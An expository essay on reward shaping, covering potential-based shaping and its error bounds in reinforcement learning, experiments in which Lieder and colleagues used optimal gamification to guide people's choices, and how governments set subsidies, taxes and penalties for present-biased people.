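A heuristic can be useful even when it comes from a poor policy, as one of their examples shows. An agent starts near the left end of a row of ten cells. Going left soon earns a reward of 0.1, and going right includes a step with a reward of −0.2, but going right is best at γ = 0.9. They computed one heuristic from the long-run values of a random policy and another from those of a myopic policy. The random policy earns less than the myopic one from the starting cell, but its values rise and fall along the row in much the same way as V*. With λ at 0.5, an agent guided by the random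 policy's values still found the best policy, while an agent guided by the myopic policy's values did not.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots support the idea that shaping helps most when the horizon is shortened too. In one task, an arm had to reach a target and lost 1 at every step until it did. At the full discount factor, the learner struggled with or without potential-based shaping. It did well much sooner with a lower discount factor and a heuristic that measured the distance to the target. For four movement tasks, the team fitted heuristics to data from earlier training. The method generally learned faster there too, though the gain was minor on one task and it may have settled on a worse solution on another. Shaping at the full discount factor did worse than no shaping, which the team attributes partly to the change in the scale of the rewards.

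On a one-legged hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and results got worse above 0.98. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a λ of 0.95 would cut the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17, which is still far longer than a myopic optimizer's single step. The designer can also raise λ as the agent gains experience, so that the agent gradually does more of the looking ahead itself.

### How accurate must the potential be?

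Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, supply the standard guarantee for an agent that relies entirely on someone's estimates of long-run value. If every Φ(s) is within ε of V*(s), an optimizer that maximizes R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

in long-run value, whatever state it starts from. That is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

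The proof first bounds the loss from one mistake. Suppose the optimizer picks action a although a* is better. Then a must have looked at least as good as a*. The potentials can overestimate the value of what follows a by at most ε and underestimate the value of what follows a* by at most ε, and discounting multiplies both errors by γ. The true action value of a is therefore at most 2γε below that of a*. At worst, the optimizer makes a mistake of this size at every step, and the total discounted loss is 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

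In the machine example, small errors in the potentials don't change the optimizer's choices. If each potential is within ε of the truth, the potentials still put Good at least 10 − 2ε above Worn. The optimizer repairs a Worn machine as long as 0.9 times that difference exceeds 6, which holds for any ε below about 1.67. Maintaining a Good machine requires a smaller difference, so the optimizer still does that too.

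Just past that point, the loss can jump to the maximum. With potentials of 58.3 for Good and 51.7 for Worn, the optimizer stops repairing. A Worn machine then stays Worn for ever and is worth 20 instead of 50. This loss of 30 equals the formula's maximum for an ε of 1.67, so the worst case does occur. An optimizer that starts with a Good machine never lets it wear out, and loses nothing until ε passes about 2.78.

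An agent with some foresight of its own can tolerate larger errors in Φ. Its reward contains those errors multiplied by γ − γ′ instead of γ, and the worst possible loss falls in the same proportion, to 2(γ − γ′)ε/(1 − γ). The table applies this to the machine, where γ = 0.9.

| Agent's discount factor γ′ | Φ(Good) − Φ(Worn) must exceed | Errors are harmless while ε is below | Largest possible loss |
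|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 18ε |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | 12ε |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 8ε |
| 0.8 | −20 | 15 | 2ε |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | 0 |

At γ′ = 0.8, the agent will still look after the machine even if the designer rates Worn almost 20 above Good. Cheng and colleagues' bound on the bias is looser, at 100ε for a fully myopic agent with γ = 0.9.

The guarantee is weak over long horizons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the formula with a 1% error in the estimates that becomes an error of up to 198% in the policy's value, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, long-run values lie between 0 and 100. An ε of 1 then permits a loss of 198, which is more than any policy could lose. The bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.5. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement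 Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for agents that evaluate uncertain outcomes by a risk measure instead of their average, so risk aversion does not make this worst case larger.

A similar limit applies when a designer scores actions directly instead of rating the states they lead to. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, another set of lecture notes, proves that if estimates of Q* are off by up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε at γ = 0.9. This limit is slightly larger than the one for state ratings because the whole score can be wrong, including the part for the immediate reward.

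The size of ε can also exaggerate the problem, because adding the same number to every potential changes none of the agent's choices. Potentials of 1,060 and 1,050 are each wrong by 1,000 but work perfectly. Errors of scale do matter here, because with potentials of 30 and 25, half the true values, a myopic optimizer maintains a Good machine but doesn't repair a Worn one. Halving the potentials would do no harm in a task where every action earns the same immediate reward. Ng and colleagues tried both a distance-based estimate and half of that estimate on a grid where every move earns a reward of −1. A myopic agent would head for the goal with either, since its choice depends only on the direction in which the potential rises.

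Close decisions need more accurate potentials, but wrong choices in them lose less value. If patching is also available for a Worn machine, repairing is better by only 0.5, and errors above about 0.56 can make a myopic optimizer patch instead. It then patches until the machine is Good again, losing about 0.9 in total. A moderate error is dangerous when it changes the ranking and the optimizer repeats the mistake forever, as it does when it stops repairing.

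Cheng and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require the designer to know V*. They call a heuristic *improvable* if, in every state, the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted rating of the next state is at least the state's own rating. From any state, a myopic optimizer rewarded according to such ratings earns at least that state's rating in the long run. The swapped potentials fail the test because they rate Worn at 60, while the best action there gives only 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 56.

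The long-run values of any actual policy pass the test. For example, if the operator always runs the machine, Good is worth 28 and Worn is worth 20. Both values are at least 30 too low, but the difference of 8 is large enough to make a myopic optimizer maintain and repair the machine. Passing the test does not guarantee good choices, however. Ratings of zero for both states also pass, but they add nothing to the immediate reward, so the optimizer keeps running the machine.

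There is less theory on how good a potential must be to speed up a far-sighted learner. Canonaco and colleagues prove that value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, needs fewer passes to guarantee a given accuracy when the potentials are closer to V* than the starting guess is. For the machine, guaranteeing values within 1 of the true ones takes 39 passes when starting from zero and 7 with potentials of 58 and 52. Bahrpeyma finds only partial analyses of this kind and notes that practice can depart from the theory. In experiments with neural networks, Müller and Kudenko improved the results of shaping by adding a constant to every potential, which in theory should make no difference.

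## Do rewards computed from long-run value make short-sighted people choose better?

They can, at least when the experimenter already knows the long-run value. In a small planning game, people chose better when the rewards they saw included shaping with Φ = V*. In a later experiment, such rewards led more people to finish a set of writing tasks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the psychologist Falk Lieder and his co-authors.

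*Gamification* means adding points, levels and badges to activities that are not games. *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2016) proposes treating the points as shaping rewards, so that a move from state s to state s′ earns γV*(s′) − V*(s). These rewards favour the same actions however far ahead a person looks, so the designer doesn't need to know how short-sighted each person is.

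### A flight game whose best route starts with losses

Players flew a plane between six cities for 24 rounds. Each city had two outgoing flights, each with a fixed gain or loss, and the round had a one-in-six chance of ending after every flight, which corresponds to a discount factor of 5/6. Two loops were profitable, and each gained 10 per lap. The better one ran from Smithsville to Jonesville, Williamsville, Bakersville and back to Smithsville, with flights worth 140, −30, −70 and −30 in that order. The other went through Clarksville instead of Williamsville, and its loss of 70 came one flight earlier. That made it worse, because the round might end before a later loss arrived. On the better loop, a player in Jonesville had to accept three losses in a row to reach the gain of 140, and the right flight from Williamsville lost 70 when the other lost only 30.

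For three of the four groups, Lieder and Griffiths changed the numbers on the map without telling the players, but they scored everyone on the original payoffs. One group saw rewards shaped with V*. Another saw rewards shaped with a rough potential based on each city's distance from Smithsville, the city with the most profitable flight. A third saw a simple bonus of 50 for every flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville, with no penalty for flying away. In all three groups, they also shifted every number by a constant to keep the average reward the same.

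| Flight | Original | Shaped with V* | Shaped with distance | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithsville → Jonesville (best) | 140 | 2 | 8 | 119 |
| Jonesville → Williamsville (best) | −30 | 2 | −22 | −51 |
| Jonesville → Clarksville | −70 | −5 | −4 | −41 |
| Williamsville → Bakersville (best) | −70 | 2 | −4 | −41 |
| Williamsville → Brownsville | −30 | −12 | −22 | −51 |
| Bakersville → Smithsville (best) | −30 | 2 | 24 | −1 |
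| Clarksville → Smithsville | −70 | 0 | −16 | −41 |
| **Median score per round** | −18.75 | +5.00 | −5.00 | −21.25 |

With V* as the potential, the best flight from every city shows 2 and the other flight shows less. These players also decided faster, taking a median of 1.14 seconds per choice instead of 1.72. Perfect play earns about 9 points per round on average, so a median of 5 is good but not perfect. A fully myopic player of the original game would lose about 29 points per round. The unaided players lost less, which suggests they looked ahead a little.

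The distance-based potential helped overall but made choices worse in three of the six cities. It assigns 70 to both Clarksville and Bakersville because each is one flight from Smithsville, but their true long-run values are about 11 and 49. As a result, the shaped rewards in Jonesville make the flight to Clarksville (−4) look better than the correct flight to Williamsville (−22). A player who adds up the rewards around whole loops can still avoid this mistake, because the best loop totals 6, while loops that go from Jonesville to Clarksville to Smithsville total −6 with a stop in Bakersville and −12 without one. As in the machine example, an error in the potential does the most harm to people who don't look ahead.

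The simple bonus misled even players who did look ahead, drawing them into a loop from Jonesville to Clarksville to Smithsville and back to Jonesville. In the original game this loop pays −70 − 70 + 140 = 0. With the bonus, the displayed rewards add up to −41 − 41 + 119 = 37 for three flights, compared with 26 for four flights on each of the profitable loops. All three loops include two bonuses per lap, but the unprofitable one is shorter, so players collect them more often. Players got worse with practice, choosing correctly in Jonesville less often in their last five rounds than in their first five. The bonus has the same flaw as the one that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle round in circles.

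### Points that people have to add up

In the first experiment, the shaping was part of the payoffs. An app usually can't change an activity's payoffs, so it has to display its points alongside them. Lieder and Griffiths tested this kind of separate display in a second experiment, which used the same game with payoffs in dollars, at a tenth of the earlier size. Some players saw stars that had no cash value but earned their character promotions.

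Players without shaping lost a median of $0.73 per round, while players with shaping built into the payoffs gained a median of $0.42. Players whose stars showed only the shaping reward lost a median of $0.50, which was not significantly better than no shaping. The instructions told these players that the flight with the higher sum of stars and dollars was better, but they had to add the two themselves. Players whose stars showed the sum gained a median of $0.17, which was not significantly different from the result with shaping built into the payoffs.

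A correctly calculated subsidy can therefore fail if it isn't part of the quantity the person compares when choosing. The stars may have succeeded more as advice about the best flight than as a reward for taking it, since the instructions told that group to pick the flight with more stars.

### Writing tasks

In 2019, the two researchers and two new co-authors published two experiments on procrastination. In the first, participants had ten days to complete five writing assignments at home. They earned $20 for finishing all five, but only $3 per hour's worth of completed assignments if they finished fewer. Some participants saw points for each assignment that reflected how much closer it brought them to the $20, with more points for harder assignments.

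Optimal points raised the share of people who finished every assignment from 56.1% to 85.2%. Giving the same number of points for every assignment did not help, as 53.6% of that group finished, compared with 58.6% of people who saw a plain list. When the optimal points were shown as virtual dollars, 92.3% finished, compared with 78.6% for ordinary points, but each group had fewer than 30 people and the difference was not significant. Most of the benefit came from getting people to start. Optimal points raised the share who completed a first assignment from about 60% to 87%, and 95% of those who completed one completed them all, with or without optimal points.

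The other experiment offered two projects, one worth $20 and one worth $1. Each had five assignments and took about an hour and a half. The optimal method gave positive points to the $20 project and negative points to the $1 project. An alternative scheme based points on the length of each task, so it rewarded both projects about equally.

| Points shown | Worked on the $1 project | Completed the $20 project |
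|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 34.9% |
| By length of task | 41.9% | 37.2% |
| Optimal | 11.1% | 42.2% |

The groups differed significantly in their work on the $1 project but not in their completion of the $20 project. Optimal points clearly kept people away from a bad investment, but the experiment is inconclusive about whether they also helped people finish a good one, perhaps because ten assignments discouraged participants in every group.

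### What the experimenters had to know

Lieder and Griffiths say that calculating optimal points requires perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's preferences. They knew the environment because they had built the flight game and set every payoff in it, so they only had to solve the Bellman equation for six cities to find V*.

The writing tasks also required knowledge of preferences, since only the writer feels the effort of writing an essay. The experimenters estimated that effort by asking other online workers how long each task would take and what a fair price would be. The workers' answers were $11.50 for the whole $20 project and $10.50 for the $1 project, so the first was worth about $8.50 more than the effort and the second about $9.50 less. These gaps were wide enough that the estimates could be off by several dollars without changing which project should get positive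 points. In ordinary life, many choices are closer, and people aren't told what finishing is worth.

These experiments support the weak version of the subsidy argument better than the strong one. The 2019 team accepts that a completely myopic person would choose well under any scheme that always gives the best action the largest reward. The simple bonus and the points for length did not do this, so their failure is little evidence about whether a reward must equal the long-run value. A better test would use a scheme that ranks the actions correctly but gets the reward sizes wrong, such as 10 points for every task in the $20 project and none for tasks in the other.

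The equal points for five assignments come closest to such a test, since they also rewarded every assignment and did not help. But nobody knows what a point was worth to the participants. If the equal points were too small to outweigh the effort of the harder assignments, they also failed the ranking condition. Points generally have this problem. Lieder and Griffiths note that multiplying all the shaping rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but that helps only people who plan ahead. A myopic person weighs the points directly against today's effort, so the designer also has to know how much effort a point is worth to that person.

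### Can people game the points?

The 2019 team claims that people cannot game incentives that satisfy the shaping theorem's conditions. The theorem rules out traps like the loop that the simple bonus created, but only within the designer's model of the task and only for people who take later rewards into account. The distance-based rewards met the theorem's conditions but still made choices worse in three cities.

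Shaping also preserves any loophole in the original reward. In the writing experiments, the website accepted an essay once it had enough words. Someone who padded an essay with filler would have earned the same points and money as someone who wrote it carefully. This was a loophole if the experimenters cared about quality, because neither the reward nor V* included it.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how the options compare in the flight game, because players must always take one of two flights and cannot affect when the round ends. It can change the comparison on a to-do list, where a person can also stop working. If each task earns an extra 50 points and a break earns none, a task that isn't worth doing can look better than a break. The condition on tasks that end applies here too, because the constant amounts to a potential that isn't zero when the person stops.

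### Letting users state what their goals are worth

Outside an experiment, somebody has to supply the payoffs. In *Optimal to-do list gamification*, Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021) have the user do this by listing goals, giving each a value and a deadline, and estimating how long each task will take. An algorithm then calculates the long-run value of completing each task, assuming that people are myopic and choose tasks by immediate reward minus the unpleasantness of the work. In an example, a student values a mathematics course at 1,000, a seminar at 500 and a master's degree at 5,000. The algorithm gives 686 points for solving the week's exercises, 683 for reading a paper for the seminar and 619 for reading the degree's exam regulations.

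The algorithm does the planning, which is hard because a list of n tasks has 2ⁿ possible states. A standard method took 193 seconds to solve a list of 16 tasks. The new method treats goals and the tasks within them separately, which let it solve lists of 800 tasks in about the same time. The points it assigns depend on the user's figures and on several guesses by the designers. The designers multiply every time estimate by 1.39, because people tend to underestimate how long work will take, and set the value of leisure to an arbitrary small number. They also add a constant to every task's points so that the total matches the stated value of all the goals.

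This first version assumed that the user could finish everything on time, and gave poor incentives when that was false. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021) removed the assumption in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, and let users say which tasks are essential and which they value for their own sake. One of their examples has two achievable goals and a third, worth 5,000, that is due in 50 units of time but needs about 500. No task towards the third goal earns more than 7 points, and the algorithm assigns stopping work a value of about 10, so a short-sighted user finishes the two achievable goals and then stops. A rule that set points by the value of the goal would have sent the user to the impossible goal first.

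In 28 test cases, a simulated short-sighted worker earned exactly as much with Consul and colleagues' approximate points as with exact ones. But the tests treated each goal's stated value as correct, and neither algorithm's tests involved real users.

It is doubtful that people can supply good values for their goals. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm that suggested goals to people, in an experiment with 259 participants. The algorithm was "actively harmful" to the quality of their goals and to their motivation. They identify helping people quantify how valuable their goals are as one problem for future work, and the to-do-list algorithms need this figure from their users.

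### A field trial with a drinking habit

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, applied the method in daily life with a chatbot that helped people build a habit of drinking water. Each day for 21 days, participants reported whether they had drunk the water they had planned to. One group gained or lost points according to a model of habit formation. Another received reminders and encouraging or neutral messages without points, and a third only reported what they had done.

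In the model, a habit has a strength s between 0 and 1. Drinking the water closes a tenth of the gap between s and 1, and missing a day reduces s by a tenth. The effort of drinking is 1 − s, so it falls as the habit grows. The health benefit arrives when s passes 0.9. The model ignores discounting, so the value of a state is the health benefit minus all the effort still needed to reach it. Drinking today removes today's effort from what remains, which raises the value by

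V*(s′) − V*(s) = 1 − s.

The chatbot multiplied this by 13 and rounded the result. A person who had drunk the water on two of the previous seven days started with s = 2/7, and would gain 9 points for drinking it on the first day or lose 4 for not drinking it.

The size of the health benefit no longer appears in the formula, so the designers had to judge only that the habit was worth its total effort, not by how much. They still had to assume how fast habits form and how the effort declines, and they used the same assumptions for everyone. The model is also weak at the very start. At s = 0, the points for drinking exactly cancel the effort and missing a day carries no penalty, so a myopic person would have no reason to begin today. Without discounting, starting tomorrow is equally good in the model.

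Participants with points reported drinking the water on an average of 14.7 of the 21 days, against 11.6 in each of the other groups. After the points stopped, all three groups reported drinking it on about five days a week, up from about two before the trial. The points group no longer had a detectable advantage, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. *Gamification of Behavior Change* did not compare the calculated points with a simpler scheme, such as the same number of points every day, so it is unclear whether basing the points on long-run value mattered or whether any points would have had the same effect.

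## How do governments set subsidies for present-biased people, and what can they not know?

A government that wants people to eat better or buy efficient cars faces much the same problem as the researchers who calculated points for the flight game. But because it did not design the choices people face, it has to find out what an investment is worth to them and how much of that worth they neglect.

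### The size of the correction

Suppose an investment costs a person c today and brings a benefit B later, with any ordinary discounting already included in B. Someone with a present bias of β invests if c is at most βB. If the government pays a subsidy S on the spot, the limit rises to βB + S. The investment is worthwhile whenever c is at most B, so the right subsidy is

S = (1 − β)B.

With B = 100 and β = 0.7, the person skips worthwhile investments that cost between 70 and 100, and a subsidy of 30 corrects this. At β = 0, the subsidy has to equal B, as it did for the myopic optimizer, which needed a subsidy of 9 to maintain its machine. The machine's present-biased owner, with β = 0.5, needs only 4.5.

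Danilowicz-Gösele and Schwager (2016), in *Subsidizing Health-Conscious Behavior Now or Later*, derive this rule for healthy goods. In their model, the best immediate subsidy is (1 − β) times the discounted health benefit of one more unit, converted into money.

The government's errors about B do less harm when the person knows B. If officials think B is 120 when it is 100, they pay 36 instead of 30, and the person invests at costs up to 106. With the same error, a myopic optimizer would receive 120 and invest at costs up to 120. The person's knowledge of B does not reduce the harm from errors about β. If officials think β is 0.6 when it is 0.7, they pay 40 instead of 30, and the person invests at costs up to 110.

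### One rate for people with different biases

An unbiased person who gets the subsidy of 30 will invest at any cost up to 130. At a cost of 125, that person gains 5, but the investment wastes 25.

Governments can rarely set a separate rate for each person. Suppose half the population has a β of 0.7, the other half is unbiased, and costs range evenly from 0 to 200. Without a subsidy, the average loss from missed investments is about 1.1 per person. With a subsidy of 30, the average loss is the same because unbiased people overinvest. The best single rate is 15, which halves the loss. Biased people then invest at costs up to 85 and unbiased people at costs up to 115.

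The figure of 15 is the average of the 30 that biased people neglect and the 0 that unbiased people neglect. Gerster and Kramm (2019), in *Correct Me If You Can*, credit Allcott and Taubinsky with the general rule that, for a choice between two options, the best uniform correction equals the average bias of the people who are indifferent between them. This is because only those people change their choice when the rate moves slightly. If unbiased people never faced a cost above 100, for example, they would all invest anyway, and the best rate would be the full 30. Officials who must set one rate therefore need to know something about people's costs, just like the designer who had to offer one payment for two machines.

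Allcott and colleagues extend the rule to a government that can both tax energy and subsidize efficient products. Buyers who ignore energy costs also tend to ignore an energy tax, so the tax mostly affects people who need little correction. The subsidy lowers the purchase price, which the biased buyers do notice. In simulations of the US car market, the best combination was a petrol tax 15% below the damage petrol does to others and a subsidy about $700 larger for a car that gets 25 miles per gallon than for one that gets 20.

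### Taxes on goods with delayed harm

Officials can also tax the tempting alternative. O’Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, use the example of potato chips, which give pleasure v now and do harm h to the eater's health later. A person should buy a bag at price p if v exceeds h + p, but a present-biased person buys it if v exceeds β(h + p). If everyone has the same β, the tax that corrects this is

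t = ((1 − β)/β)(h + p).

O'Donoghue and Rabin treat money spent today as a future cost, because it reduces what the person can buy later. The buyer therefore discounts the tax too, so for h + p = 100 and β = 0.7, the tax is about 43 rather than 30.

If only a share φ of people are biased and pleasures range evenly, the best uniform tax is

t = [φβ(1 − β)/(φβ² + 1 − φ)](h + p).

If the health cost is twice the price and half the population has a β of 0.9, the tax is 14.9% of the price. If only a fifth of people have that bias, the tax is 5.6%.

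O'Donoghue and Rabin also prove that some positive tax is better than none whenever some people are present-biased and the rest are unbiased. The same argument works for the subsidy. A subsidy of 1 changes the choices of unbiased people whose costs lie between 100 and 101, each of whom wastes at most 1. It also changes the choices of people with a β of 0.7 whose costs lie between 70 and 71, each of whom gains at least 29. A small subsidy therefore helps far more than it hurts, even if officials know neither β nor B precisely.

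A tax on chips can even leave unbiased people better off. Biased people buy more chips and so pay more tax, and if the government returns the revenue in equal shares, unbiased people get back more than they paid. An investment subsidy also shifts money towards unbiased people, who collect the subsidy more often because they invest more often.

### Why the payment has to come early

The chip tax grows without limit as β approaches 0, because the buyer gives less and less weight to the tax itself. At β = 0.1 the tax would be nine times h + p, and at β = 0 no tax of this kind would work. A delayed subsidy has the same weakness.

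Some real programmes pay the subsidy immediately, and others pay it later. Danilowicz-Gösele and Schwager describe a year-long pilot in Massachusetts in which the US Department of Agriculture immediately credited people on food assistance with 30 cents for every dollar they spent on fruit and vegetables. Participants ate 26% more of the targeted foods. Some health insurers instead give a rebate to customers who make no claims over a certain period.

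Danilowicz-Gösele and Schwager compare an immediate subsidy for healthy consumption with a later subsidy for good health, each set at the level that fully corrects the bias. The later subsidy always costs the government more. If people spend none of the extra income on the healthy good, it costs 1/β times as much, or 43% more at a β of 0.7. If they spend some of it on the healthy good, the gap narrows, because people value a payment that will lead their future selves to live more healthily.

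They also ask what happens if the government is as short-sighted as its citizens. Such a government does not want to change its citizens' behaviour today but would like to change it from next year. Next year's government will feel the same, so a plan to start later would never take effect. Today's government will introduce the subsidy now only if it gives the later gains enough weight. In a simple case with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and a constant health benefit per unit, β must be at least 0.11. A wholly myopic government would never introduce the subsidy.

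Taxes usually do some economic damage, so a subsidy costs more than the money it transfers. Suppose everyone has a β of 0.7, the costs of investing are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and raising each dollar of revenue wastes ten cents. The best subsidy for a benefit of 100 then falls from 30 to about 19, and nearly four fifths of the money goes to people who would have invested anyway. If raising each dollar wastes more than about 43 cents, the best subsidy is zero. An AI's designer can apply the full correction because the subsidy is only reward, which doesn't have to be raised through taxes.

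### Estimating the bias

Allcott and colleagues propose using sales to measure how much buyers undervalue fuel costs. A buyer who weighs costs correctly should react equally to an extra dollar of lifetime fuel costs and an extra dollar on the price. If $100 of extra fuel costs reduces sales only as much as a $70 price increase, buyers at the margin give fuel costs a weight of β = 0.7. For a car that saves B = $1,000 of fuel, they neglect (1 − β)B = $300 of the savings. Economists can use this method without knowing whether the cause is present bias, inattention or mistaken beliefs.

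In the simulated car market, a policy based on this estimate achieved 94 to 99% of the gains from the best combination of tax and subsidy. The simulations included patterns of bias that would be extremely hard to measure directly.

Estimates from real markets vary, however. In 1979 Hausman found that people buying air conditioners weighed price against running costs as if they discounted the future by 15 to 25% a year, more than most of them paid to borrow. Gately estimated rates of 45 to 300% for refrigerators. But Allcott and colleagues cite a review by Greene of 25 studies of car buyers, in which 12 studies suggested that buyers undervalue fuel costs, eight that they value them correctly and five that they overvalue them. If the five are right, even a small subsidy for efficient cars is a mistake.

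The bias is hard to estimate partly because an analyst can infer only the product βB from people's choices, and must already know the benefit B to work out β. Suppose the efficient car really saves its buyers $700 because they drive less than the analyst assumes, and they value that saving in full. An analyst who believes the saving is $1,000 will infer a weight of 0.7 and recommend a $300 subsidy to correct a bias that doesn't exist.

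Lockwood (2016), in *Essays in Optimal Taxation*, uses reported well-being to get around this. Lockwood argues that work is also an investment, since the effort of finding a job or earning a promotion comes before the reward. US welfare reforms in the 1990s led many single mothers on low incomes to work more. Lockwood infers from their wages before the reforms how much pay they demanded for extra work when the choice was their own. After the reforms they worked and consumed more, and their reported well-being did not fall, so the extra consumption apparently made up for the extra work. Lockwood takes the gap between the pay they had demanded for a given amount of extra work and the consumption that made up for it as a measure of bias.

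Lockwood concludes that present bias is concentrated among people with low incomes. In simulations, the best policy was to subsidize their work about as much as the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low-income workers, already does. The estimate depends on well-being surveys being comparable across years when many things besides welfare policy changed.

In the Massachusetts food pilot, consumption rose 26%, which shows that people responded to the 30-cent subsidy. But it would have risen by the same amount whether the right rate was 10 cents or 60.

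### The knowledge objection

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that officials can't know enough to correct people's choices. Officials would need to know people's true preferences, the size of each bias, how biases interact and how far people already compensate for them. Even if officials estimate β correctly, a person with a β of 0.7 may already behave like an unbiased person because they have found a way to stick to long-term plans, such as making a commitment to a friend. The subsidy of 30 would then lead that person to overinvest.

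Rizzo and Whitman also question whether the patient preference is the true one. O'Donoghue and Rabin answer that people disapprove of their own impatience at every moment except when they give in to it. This is a reason to favour the patient preference, but whose view should count is a matter of judgement that we cannot settle by measuring β.

O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that most individuals know their own interests better than officials do. But they argue that a tax, unlike a ban, leaves the choice with the individual, and that a modest tax does little harm to anyone who was already choosing well. Modest corrections can also remove much of the loss from bias. If everyone has the same bias and costs are evenly distributed, half the right subsidy removes three quarters of that loss, because it corrects the most harmful mistakes first.

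Their other reply is a scheme that relies on people's knowledge of their own tastes. The government imposes a high tax on chips but sells one-cent licences to buy them tax-free in future. People choosing for next month weigh pleasure against health without present bias, so only those for whom the chips are worthwhile will want a licence. If people know their future tastes, nearly everyone then consumes the right amount, and officials need only set the tax high enough to deter anyone without a licence.

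The scheme is less reliable when tastes are uncertain. People may buy a licence on a day when they crave chips and wrongly expect the craving to last. If they eat too many chips because they underestimate the harm, choosing in advance doesn't help, and they would be better off with the plain tax.

Gerster and Kramm use the size of each purchase as evidence of bias. They write a person's perceived value as the true value plus a bias. Someone with an unusually high perceived value is more likely to have a positive bias, even if biases average zero and are unrelated to true values. If both are normally distributed and true values have nine times the variance of biases, bias accounts for an average of a tenth of any gap between a person's perceived value and the population average. A government can therefore charge a higher rate on larger purchases and concentrate the correction on the people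 who probably need it. In the market for light bulbs, such a schedule did substantially better than a single rate. But the government has to know how values and biases are distributed across the population, and it can't use everything it learns, because people stop choosing the options meant for them if the correction rises too steeply.

None of these schemes would work on a completely myopic person, one with a β of 0. A licence bought today brings benefits only later, so such a person would pay nothing for it. The designer also couldn't infer B from that person's choices, since βB is zero whatever B is.

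### When the designer knows the task but not the bias

A present-biased person may start a project that takes several steps and then give up. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) model such a project as a graph. Each point is a stage, and each arrow is a task that has a cost and leads to a later stage. At every stage, the person chooses the path to the goal with the lowest perceived cost, which counts the next task in full and multiplies all later costs by β. The person does the next task and then plans again, without expecting to be biased at later stages. Reaching the goal earns a reward r, and the person quits if the perceived cost of continuing exceeds βr.

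In one of their examples, a student has three weeks to finish two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. The student has a β of 0.5 and gets a reward of 16 for finishing the course. In the first week, the best plan seems to be to rest and then do one project in each remaining week, for a perceived effort of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. In the second week, doing one project has a perceived effort of 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, while putting both off has 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the student puts them off. In the last week, the two projects take 9 units of effort and the reward feels like 8, so the student drops out.

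The teacher could raise the reward to 18, or set a deadline for the first project at the end of week two, in which case a reward of 12 would be enough. A fine of slightly more than 0.5 for missing that date would work just as well, and the student would never have to pay it.

*On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) studies such fines in general. A designer can imitate any ban with a large enough fine, so fines are at least as effective as bans. At best, they reduce the required reward by a factor of almost 1/β. If the designer knows which route the person should take, they can easily calculate fines that keep the person on it without collecting money.

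In this example, it hardly matters if the teacher doesn't know each student's β. With a fine of slightly more than 1 and a reward of 14, every student with a β between 0.4 and 1 finishes the course. A student with a β of 0.4 would need a reward of 14 even if the teacher knew their β.

Albers and Kraft (2017), in *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, prove that not knowing β at most doubles the reward a designer needs, for any graph and any range of β above zero. They compare the reward needed when one set of fines has to work for every β in the range with the reward needed when the designer knows that β is the most demanding value in the range. In the worst case they found, the first was only 1.1 times the second.

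The proof constructs the fines. Let b be the lowest possible β. The designer finds the route that minimizes the highest cost perceived by a person with β = b, and calls this minimum α. Fines can only raise costs, so this person needs a reward of at least α/b. People with a higher β will also follow the route for that reward, because they give the reward more weight.

The designer must then keep people from starting something they will abandon, first by setting prohibitive fines on every task that is on neither the route nor a cheapest path to the goal. Where a cheapest path leaves the route, the designer charges a fine equal to the cost of the most expensive task on that path before it rejoins the route. Anyone willing to pay that fine will be willing to do the tasks that follow. Each fine matches a cost already on the path, so the fines at most double the perceived cost of staying on the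 route, and a reward of 2α/b is enough for everyone.

The bound applies to fines combined with a single reward at the goal, when each person's β stays fixed. If β can change from step to step, the bound becomes 1 plus the ratio of the highest possible β to the lowest. For a β that varies between 0.5 and 1, the bound is 3.

The best incentives can be hard to compute even for a designer who knows everything. The table gives results for a graph with n stages. Except in the last row, the limits in the last column hold unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems that now seem intractable have fast solutions. The limit in the last row holds unless a similar and equally doubtful equality is true.

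| Incentive | Designer's knowledge of β | A fast method can get within this factor of the optimum | No fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing options | Exact | 1 + √n | √n/4 |
| Rewards along the way | Exact | None | Any factor |
| Fines | Exact | 2 | Less than 1.08 |
| Fines | A range, with β fixed | 2 | Less than 1.08 |
| Fines | A range, with β changing | 1 + highest β/lowest β | Any constant factor |

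The results for removing options and for rewards along the way come from Albers and Kraft (2016), *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*. Rewards along the way are hard to optimize partly because a designer can motivate people with rewards that they will never collect. In one example, a family wants Alice to wash its car, which takes 1 unit of effort. It offers her 10 euros if she then cleans her room, which takes 6. With a β of 1/3, the whole plan has a perceived cost of 1 + (6 − 10)/3 = −1/3, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then takes 6 units of effort for a reward that feels like 3.33, so she stops, and the family pays nothing. Even deciding whether a designer can motivate someone without paying any rewards is intractable in general.

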